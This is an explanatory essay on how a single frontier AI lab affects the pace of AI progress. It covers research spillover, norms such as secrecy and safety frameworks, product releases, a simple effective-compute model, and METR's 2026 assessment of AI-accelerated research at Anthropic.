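# How a single AI lab affects the pace of AI progress

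## What it means for one lab to change the pace of AI

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Only a handful exist, and the best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Developing a cutting-edge model now costs billions of dollars. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an overview of the industry in the second quarter of that year, counts five companies that can afford this and names two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, as setting the pace.

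Because so few firms lead AI development, people have long argued about how much any one of them affects timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. If Anthropic had never existed, or if OpenAI stopped tomorrow, would AI that can do a scientist's whole job arrive later, and if so, by a week or by five years? Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can push its rivals towards safer practice more strongly than a trailing one can, but he grants that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

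### Three channels

A lab's actions reach the rest of the field through its research, through the norms it helps to set and through its releases.

A lab acts through the research channel when it finds a better method and others learn of it through papers, products, departing staff, copying or theft. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are an example. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) placed models from many companies on a single scale of capability and found that every model that advanced the frontier after that autumn was a reasoning model, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

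A norm is a practice that labs follow because others do or expect it. For example, labs usually keep their training figures secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well successive OpenAI models predict text, while admitting that it gave competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stood. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with the equivalent curve for Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report in the Chinese technology press. One exchange between two companies is at most the start of a norm. Neither disclosure makes any model better, but if labs regularly published such figures, the practice could make an agreed speed limit workable, or it could simply show each lab how fast it must move to keep up.

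Product releases influence customers, investors and rivals. The standard example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and which drew money and competitors into the field. A release also shows rivals that something works before anyone tells them how, so a launch like o1's influences the field both as a product and as a source of research information.

### Which pace?

Writers on this subject often confuse three quantities: the date a capability first exists anywhere, the best lab's rate of progress, and the whole field's rate of progress.

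A recent finding shows how much they can differ. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and points out that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump and an otherwise steady trend. They would also get the first of the three quantities wrong, because a capability exists from the day a lab has it, even if the lab releases it later.

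METR's figure is about one lab. Anthropic redacted much of the explanation for the speedup, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said one reason was that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. If the redaction works, Anthropic can speed up without the rest of the field doing the same. The model in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes that every developer benefits from better hardware and algorithms, which the paper calls a simplification because a frontier company may keep its innovations from spreading.

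Public indices blur the distinction further. According to Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best score on the group's Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks, accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Because this trend tracks only the best score, it would look the same whether one lab had pulled ahead alone or five had advanced together.

People concerned with timelines usually care about the first quantity, and a lab's effect on it depends on the lab's position. A leader brings the date forward even if it speeds up only itself, but a lab that is behind can double its speed without changing the date, unless it overtakes the leader or something it learns spreads to other labs.

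### Counterfactual effect and replaceability

A lab's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the lab had acted differently or, in a separate comparison, had never existed. If Anthropic had never existed, many of its researchers would have worked for its rivals, which would also have bought a good share of its chips. Counting everything Anthropic has produced as its counterfactual effect therefore overstates that effect.

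Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the same thing, and how soon. Suppose a lab publishes a training method in January that a rival would have found in July. Everyone has a better method for six months, but from July they have the same one they would have had anyway. A capability that was due in March may well arrive early, while one due three years later arrives when it would have anyway. The exception is if somebody used those six months to build something lasting, such as a second method based on the first, or a data centre that investors would not otherwise have paid for.

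The gap between labs doesn't show how soon rivals would have made the same advances on their own, because labs read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and study one another's products. Ho and colleagues found the top ten models within about 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the frontier rises 0.55 units a year, a gap of a little over four months. That is how quickly a rival follows when it can learn from the leader. Without the leader, the same rival might have taken much longer, but we can't observe how long.

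### How far a gift of progress moves the date

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI model's capability as depending on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency is defined here as the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability, so halving that compute doubles the efficiency. In the simplest version, capability depends only on the product of training compute and efficiency, which economists call effective compute.

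Let the logarithm of efficiency grow at a rate *a* and the logarithm of compute at a rate *c*. The logarithm of effective compute then grows at *a* + *c*, and some target capability arrives when it crosses a fixed line. Now let one lab make the field a lasting gift of *d* months of algorithmic progress, meaning an improvement that would otherwise have taken *d* months of ordinary work. The logarithm of effective compute jumps by *a* × *d*. Since it climbs by *a* + *c* each month anyway, the target date comes forward by

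*d* × *a* / (*a* + *c*) months.

The answer is smaller than *d* because the gift saves algorithmic work only. Compute still has to grow at its own rate.

The best-known recent estimate of *a* comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to a single scale. To estimate how much extra compute alone raises capability, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, comparing models that share a training recipe but differ in size. They attributed the rest of frontier models' gains to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The uncertainty ranges from no improvement to fiftyfold, largely because the three families give different estimates. Two imply fourfold and fivefold, and the third implies twentyfold.

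This example assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, though Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year since 2010. Then *a* is ln 6, or 1.79, *c* is ln 4, or 1.39, and the fraction is 0.56. Three months of algorithmic progress therefore move the date by about 1.7 months. The same result follows without logarithms. At sixfold growth a year, efficiency grows by a factor of 1.57 in three months. Effective compute grows 24-fold a year, so it grows by the same factor in about 1.7 months.

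The fraction can be roughly checked without the fourfold assumption. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier rises 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms would add about 0.30 units a year if compute stayed constant, so the fraction is about 0.54.

For frontier models, using other estimates of efficiency growth changes the answer less than one might expect. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at small scale to tenfold a year for the whole process. The lowest estimate at frontier scale is 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how far a lasting gain of three months moves the date under different growth rates.

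| Efficiency growth a year | Compute doubles each year | Compute grows fourfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.7 months | 1.2 months |
| 3-fold | 1.8 months | 1.3 months |
| 6-fold | 2.2 months | 1.7 months |
| 10-fold | 2.3 months | 1.9 months |

A given gift speeds up progress more when compute grows more slowly, and if compute didn't grow at all, the gift would move progress forward by the full three months. That case is less unlikely than it sounds. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some of them far fewer. This is a hint from one leading lab that fourfold growth may be too high an estimate for the recent past.

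The calculation so far assumes that the gift is lasting. If only a share *s* of it survives to the target date, the shift shrinks to *s* × *d* × *a* / (*a* + *c*). Suppose rivals' own discoveries would have made up half of the remaining difference every six months. After two years a sixteenth is left, and the gift of three months moves the date by about three days. Follow-on work can easily matter more than the discovery. If other researchers had meanwhile used the method to produce one further month of progress that would not otherwise have happened by the target date, that would move the date by another seventeen days.

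### What the formula leaves out

The formula's largest omission is feedback from AI to research, since it holds *a* constant however good the algorithms become. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, chiefly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, a constant *a* is a knife-edge between slowing and accelerating growth. If each advance makes the next one harder on balance, growth slows as efficiency rises, and an early gift fades even without rivals. If AI's help with research outweighs that drag, growth accelerates and the gift compounds. They estimate that the tipping point is a 15% rise in research productivity for each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index, and that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and is increasing.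 On those numbers early gifts still fade, though slowly, but they describe the calibration as very rough.

Researchers disagree about how much of the recent acceleration AI itself has caused. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that counting this growth in computing power brings AI's share below half.

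That argument is relevant to investment, the formula's second omission. Money buys compute for training, which raises *c*, and compute for experiments, which raises *a* as well. Tadepalli uses a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress varies with research compute to the power 0.45, so doubling the compute speeds progress by 37%. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) gives a corresponding exponent of about 0.20 for a broader measure of AI output that includes papers and patents, so doubling would add only 15%. With either exponent, a lab that draws new money into the field affects the date, and the formula leaves out that effect.

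The two growth rates are also not really independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many improvements help mainly at large scale. If so, big labs gain more from a given discovery, and a halt in compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too. The formula also assumes steady growth, so it leaves out the possibility of a hardware overhang, which is computing power that current methods can't fully use but a new method suddenly could.

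### Four positions

Most disagreements about a single lab's influence come from emphasising different terms in this calculation. Some people think research matters most, because a leading lab's discoveries are large and hard to replace, so *d* is big and most of it lasts. Others think norms matter most, because habits of publishing, testing and caution spread to every lab and change the rate of progress for years. A third group thinks product launches matter most, because they bring in money and competitors, which raises both *c* and *a*. Sceptics think one lab changes little, because its rivals would soon have done the same and *s* is close to zero by the time any important capability is due.

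## The case that research matters most

People who put research first argue that better methods have driven most recent progress in AI, and that a method rarely stays inside the lab that found it. Kaplan (2026) supports the first claim in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, though he thinks computing power may be the resource that AI research needs most.

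Kaplan's figures also show how much a single method, reinforcement learning, can improve a model. Labs train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and researchers measure its errors as pretraining loss, where lower is better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Kaplan compared the pretraining loss of past models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to IT之家, GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a considerably lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

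Almost all of the 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 therefore came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024, so if the two indices are comparable, the gain equals roughly thirteen months of progress. OpenAI achieved it within seven months of releasing GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the method can't account for the whole gain. Still, OpenAI quickly followed o1 with o3, which it announced in December 2024. Obsolete's *We are in a New Paradigm of AI Progress* reports that o3 solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems on which the best earlier result was about 2%.

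Similar gains then appeared elsewhere. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Kaplan's index. The larger jump came in February 2025 with 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability across the field and tested how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models drove it. This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring a change in the field's speed that began with one lab's product, though it can't show how soon another lab would have started the same change.

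Pretraining improved much less over the same years. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning. The pattern is weaker among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, with pretraining quality held fixed, open reasoning models improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Even among open models, then, about half the speed of improvement came from changes that a lab can make to a base model it already has.

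### How a finding leaves the lab

At first, only a few people at one company know about a finding. Publishing a paper spreads it most completely, because the paper gives the method, the settings and usually some of the mistakes to avoid.

The work behind GPT-3 is the classic case. In January 2020 OpenAI published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", with Kaplan and Sam McCandlish among its main authors. The paper showed that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, its data and its compute grow. Each tenfold increase in well-used compute cut the loss by about 11%. A company could now estimate what a very large training run would achieve before paying for it. That May, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), over ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. GPT-3 could pick up a new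 task from a few examples in the prompt, and the paper explained how OpenAI had built it.

Staff who change labs take their judgement with them, along with knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a months-long training run from collapsing. Amodei, McCandlish and Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with Kaplan and several others. By that December Anthropic was publishing research on its own 52-billion-parameter model. Companies can sue over stolen documents, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor.

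Competitors can learn from a product even when its maker doesn't publish the full method. OpenAI kept the details of o1's method secret and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. But it announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and it published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think. It also charged customers for the hidden reasoning, so anyone with an account could see how much of it each problem took. A rival's researchers could use this information to decide where to put their effort.

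Developers could also copy a strong model's outputs through distillation, which means collecting its answers to many questions and training another model on them. A Stanford group did this in March 2023 with 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Researchers at Berkeley tested such copies later that year and found that the copies matched ChatGPT's style much better than its accuracy. The technique worked better for reasoning. In early 2025 another group that included Stanford researchers took 1,000 worked solutions from a Google reasoning model and trained an open Chinese model on them in under half an hour on sixteen chips. The resulting model beat the preview version of OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics. Hiding a model's raw reasoning makes this kind of copying harder, which is one reason OpenAI hid o1's.

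Finally, a lab can save time just by learning that something works. Suppose it has ten ideas for improving its models, only one of them works, and testing each takes three months. Trying them in random order would take 5.5 tests on average, or sixteen and a half months. If a rival's launch narrows the options to two, the average falls to 1.5 tests, or four and a half months, which saves the lab a year even if it learns nothing about how to carry out the idea.

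The case for research depends on ideas being harder to find than to copy. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Jakub Pachocki's view that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. If he is right, a rival may need only a few months to copy an idea it would have taken years to find.

### How long copying takes

OpenAI's best-known advances give some dates to work with. "Comparable" is a loose word here, since the followers differ in data, language and purpose.

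| OpenAI's model | What OpenAI disclosed | Comparable models elsewhere | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | A detailed paper | DeepMind's Gopher, complete in December 2020 and public in December 2021 | 7 months to exist, 19 to appear |
| | | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | 24 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Test results, almost nothing on method | Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023 | 9 months |
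| | | Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 12 months |
| o1, September 2024 | The general approach and some graphs | DeepSeek's R1 preview, November 2024 | 2 months |
| | | DeepSeek's full R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| | | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 5 months |

OpenAI disclosed the most about GPT-3, and rivals took longest to match it. In 2020 few organisations had the chips and engineers for a training run of that size, and many researchers doubted that size alone was worth the money. By late 2024 a dozen companies had good base models that they could improve with a better second stage of training. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, built R1 on a base model it had released only a month earlier. How fast a finding spreads seems to depend more on how many labs are ready to use it and what it costs to try than on whether the discoverer writes it up, though three cases are very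 little evidence.

R1 also shows that a lab's training method stays secret only until another capable lab works it out and publishes it. OpenAI launched o1 without explaining how to train such a model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained them. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of o1's core ideas.

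The o1 dates overstate OpenAI's influence if its rivals were already working toward similar models, and there is reason to think some were. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. The release of o1 probably gave DeepSeek confidence that the approach deserved a large investment.

### When research speeds up research

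An advance matters more if it helps produce the next one. Until recently, the evidence that advances do this came mostly from the labs' own impressions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the most detailed outside study so far.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, records of algorithmic efficiency, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

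The main public measurement uses AECI, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The doubling and the range of 1.3 to 3 given earlier are METR's broader judgement, which covers well-defined tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Even 1.4 would mean almost seventeen months of progress in a year.

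METR is very unsure of the 80% share it credits to AI, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is more confident that growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if it had begun to grow faster. METR saw the internal figures and concluded that it had not. Kaplan's disclosure about the training compute of the 2026 Claude models supports that conclusion. This evidence does not rule out compute for experiments as a cause, and Tadepalli bases his lower estimate of AI's share on that compute.

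The index's weaknesses could bias the result in either direction. It concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But METR notes that some growth rates have risen again recently and that the index has at times understated improvements in real use. Three of the unreleased models behind the figure of 1.9 finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 without the newest models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

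Doubling a lab's overall pace takes much more than doubling the pace of its research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to supply the whole increase, and Cotra estimates that they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. In the earlier example, where methods improve sixfold a year and compute grows fourfold, the required multiple is 2 + *c*/*a*, or about 2.8.

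New methods require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments doesn't speed up, progress in methods rises only with the square root of labour. Research that is two to three times faster then requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Since faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the guess to about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. That is close to Cotra's guess, but METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company.

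In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, and experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since records began in January 2025. OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, so the increase was not due to agents alone. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

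OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs and 25% of attempts at writing the software that serves models to users. As agents take over the work they do well, people spend more of their time on the remaining work, which then limits the pace of research.

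OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its compute, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is a lot, but far less than a tenfold gain. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. OpenAI's pretraining sped up sharply in 2026, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute and only partly to automation, The Free Press Journal reports.

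The METR study and OpenAI's reports therefore describe different degrees of acceleration, and the companies may really differ. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, would put more weight on OpenAI's task records. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut problems, and that the length of the tasks that agents can reliably finish inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. That criticism also applies to AECI, which is a reason to lean towards the lower part of METR's range, though the evidence that Anthropic redacted might answer the criticism.

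### One lab in three

When one lab's research speeds up, the effect on the field depends on how much labs share their findings. Suppose three equal labs each make one useful finding a month, and the findings are equally valuable and never overlap. Then one lab doubles its output.

If the labs share everything immediately, each goes from three new findings a month to four, so the whole field's research moves a third faster. If they share nothing, the first lab goes from one finding a month to two, and the others stay at one. An intermediate case is that half of each lab's findings reach the others.

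| Share of findings that spreads | Each lab's pace before | First lab afterwards | Other labs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 a month | 2 (100% faster) | 1 (no change) |
| Half | 2 a month | 3 (50% faster) | 2.5 (25% faster) |
| All | 3 a month | 4 (33% faster) | 4 (33% faster) |

The first lab's percentage gain is smallest when labs share everything, because most of what it used already came from elsewhere. Real labs often discover the same things, so the benefit of sharing is smaller than the table implies.

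Findings also take time to spread. Suppose each finding takes eight months to reach the other labs. For eight months after the first lab doubles its output, its rivals continue at their old pace. Then its findings start to reach them at the new rate, and all three labs again move a third faster than they did at the start. The first lab stays eight findings ahead, which is two months' work at the new pace. The delay sets the rivals back once but has no lasting effect on their speed. Secrecy keeps the rest of the field at its old pace only if it stops findings from getting out at all or holds them back until they are worthless.

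### Can a lab keep its findings to itself?

The main objection to the research case is that leading labs now publish little of what matters, so a discovery speeds up only the lab that makes it. Anthropic's redactions to the METR study are a recent example of the effort labs put into keeping their work private. If the objection is right, the field is close to the top row of the table, and new methods no longer spread the way GPT-3's did.

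Products reveal some discoveries more readily than others. o1 is good evidence for the usual reply that products and staff carry findings out anyway, but it was unusually visible, since any user could watch the model take longer and do better. Many advances reduce the training compute needed for a given capability, and a customer sees nothing of these except perhaps a lower price, which could equally come from cheaper chips or a thinner profit margin. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without revealing how its maker trained it with so little compute. Findings like these spread mainly through staff, which is slow and uneven.

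Outsiders can learn even less from an unreleased model. Anthropic had been using the models behind METR's highest estimates internally for weeks or months without any customer using them, so whatever made them better could reach other companies only through departing staff or theft. Automation may eventually reduce how much departing staff can pass on, since a company whose agents do most of the research needs fewer people who understand all of it. That hasn't happened yet. OpenAI's specialists in later training and safety told the company that people supplied all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and those people can change jobs. Some of their colleagues in pretraining, however, had developed ideas jointly with the company's coding agent.

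The most likely position is near the middle of the table, with visible ideas spreading in months and efficiency gains more slowly. But even complete secrecy would answer only part of the research case, because it would stop a lab's work from raising the field's average pace but not from bringing forward the date at which a capability first exists. Suppose a target is three years away at the earlier growth rates of sixfold a year for methods and fourfold for compute. If one of the three labs doubles its output and shares everything, the pace of capability rises by 19% and the target is reached about six months early. If that lab shares nothing and was already improving its methods sixfold a year on its own, its pace rises by 56% and it reaches the target about thirteen months early, while its rivals reach it when they would have anyway. Both figures assume that the lab can keep up its doubled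 output for the whole period, which it may not manage because ideas are getting harder to find.

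## The case that norms matter most

When one lab keeps its findings secret, the field loses that lab's discoveries, but when every lab does it, each has to work almost alone. People who put norms first argue that a lab's influence on shared practices outlasts any discovery. The effect of a discovery fades as rivals' own work catches up, while a shared practice changes every lab's speed for as long as the labs keep it up.

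In the earlier example, methods improve sixfold a year and compute grows fourfold. Suppose a new norm cut *a*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, by a tenth at every lab. A target three years away would arrive about two months late, and one six years away about four months late. By contrast, a lasting gain of three months of algorithmic progress brought the target 1.7 months closer, however distant it was.

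Only habits that affect research add up like this. If every lab tests each model for a month before release, the public gets each model a month later, but the delays don't accumulate as long as researchers train the next model during that month. And if staff already use the new model, the tests don't slow research at all.

### How a practice spreads

Labs compete for the same researchers, and Amodei describes how Anthropic uses this competition to spread responsible practices. He writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

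He doesn't name a practice or a company, so his account is hard to check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because Anthropic hires for cultural fit, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it. Outsiders could observe an older case at Apple. The company rarely let its AI researchers publish until December 2016, when its director of AI research, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, told a conference that they now could. Academics had been warning that Apple was losing recruits because of its secrecy.

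A template makes a practice easier to copy. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked with METR to develop and pitch the idea of a responsible scaling policy, a document that specifies which safeguards a lab needs before its models reach given levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023, and a week later METR published a general description that any company could use. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy, which he explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

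Laws can then impose the practice on companies that never wanted to copy it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. In Karnofsky's experience, regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet, and policymakers care enormously about not slowing the industry. So a lab can get a practice into law most easily when it slows developers only a little, which is a problem for anyone who hopes norms will slow AI down.

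### From open papers to secrecy

AI research was unusually open for most of the 2010s. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, and OpenAI built the first GPT on it a year later.

OpenAI was also among the first to restrict what it published. In its April 2018 charter, it predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. The staged release delayed the full model by nine months but did not withhold the knowledge of how to make one. OpenAI had published a paper describing the model, and in August two recent graduates of Brown University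 released their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI again explained its method when it released GPT-3 in 2020, but it kept the model on its own servers and sold access. In March 2023, it released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, hardware, data or training method, citing both competition and safety. Less than a week earlier, Anthropic had said that it generally didn't publish research that makes models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up the field.

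Google disclosed less about its models after OpenAI released GPT-4, but its decision to hold back research seems to have come earlier. Its April 2022 paper on PaLM gave the model's size, design and training hardware, while its May 2023 report on PaLM 2 withheld the size and most of the design. The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, had told staff in February 2023, a month before GPT-4, to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. ChatGPT had alarmed Google, and the company was protecting its business. OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 can at most have made Google's policy easier to defend. Companies with less of a lead to protect kept publishing, including Meta with its Llama models in 2023 and DeepSeek with R1 in 2025.

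This history also shows that the need to recruit researchers doesn't always lead labs to publish. Researchers like to publish, and in 2016 that was enough to change Apple's policy. By 2023, a leading lab had so much to lose commercially from publishing that it could decline to do so, even if that disappointed researchers.

### Why Anthropic redacted METR's evidence

By 2026 Anthropic was applying the same reasoning to what others wrote about it. The previous autumn, METR (2025) had reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and found the redactions justified on balance.

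METR's study of acceleration dealt with more sensitive material. Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic cut even the detailed description of the data METR's staff had seen, according to passages thezvi quotes. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the study, includes Anthropic's stated aim of removing confidential information that could advance other developers.

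McCandlish didn't want to show rivals how to progress faster, because that would worsen the risks METR was worried about. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he also called the details commercially sensitive. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons. Either reason could explain the cuts, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have made them for safety alone.

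The cuts are a problem for anyone who wants AI to slow down. METR complained that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than it considers ideal, and governments that wanted to agree to limit the pace of AI progress would need much the same evidence that Anthropic removed. The industry has not settled on this kind of secrecy, since OpenAI published its record of pretraining progress in the same month.

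### Whether secrecy slows the field

Secrecy reduces spillover, which slows the labs that would have used the findings. It also makes labs repeat one another's work. An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Three labs are looking for a better training method among twelve candidates. Only one works, and each takes a lab a month to test. If the labs share results and divide the list, they test three candidates a month. If they work in secret, each goes through the whole list in its own random order.

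| | First lab succeeds | Average lab succeeds | Last lab succeeds | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared results | 2.5 months | 2.5 months | 2.5 months | 7.5 lab-months |
| Secrecy | 3.5 months | 6.5 months | 9.5 months | 19.5 lab-months |

For a single method, secrecy delays the first success by only a month, because any of the three labs searching separately might succeed early. The other two labs lose far more time, and the three together do twelve extra months of work.

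The result changes if each method builds on the one before. A lab can't start on one method until it has found the previous one, and no lab is lucky every time. Finding ten methods in a row would take 25 months with sharing, but about 56 months under secrecy, even for the fastest of the three labs. Over a long chain of discoveries, complete secrecy would slow the leader as well as its rivals.

The real effects of secrecy are smaller because competing labs that publish still don't divide the research between them, and secretive labs still leak ideas through products and departing staff. Secrecy can also speed up research, since a lab that can keep a discovery to itself has more reason to fund the work. Secrecy grew from 2023 to 2026 while frontier progress sped up, so other forces were clearly stronger, though progress might have been faster still if the labs had kept publishing. Of the practices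 that clearly spread between labs, secrecy is the most likely to have changed the speed of research, but the leading labs had commercial reasons to adopt it without anyone's example.

### Safety frameworks

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to hold back a model that proved too risky until stronger safeguards were ready. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the policy as the first of its kind and notes that other leading companies then released their own versions.

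They did so at very different speeds. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Meta followed in February 2025. In *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, notes that Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's and writes that if safety is a race to the top, "it's not a very fast one". By then METR could list policies from eight companies. The other four were Amazon, Microsoft, xAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi firm.

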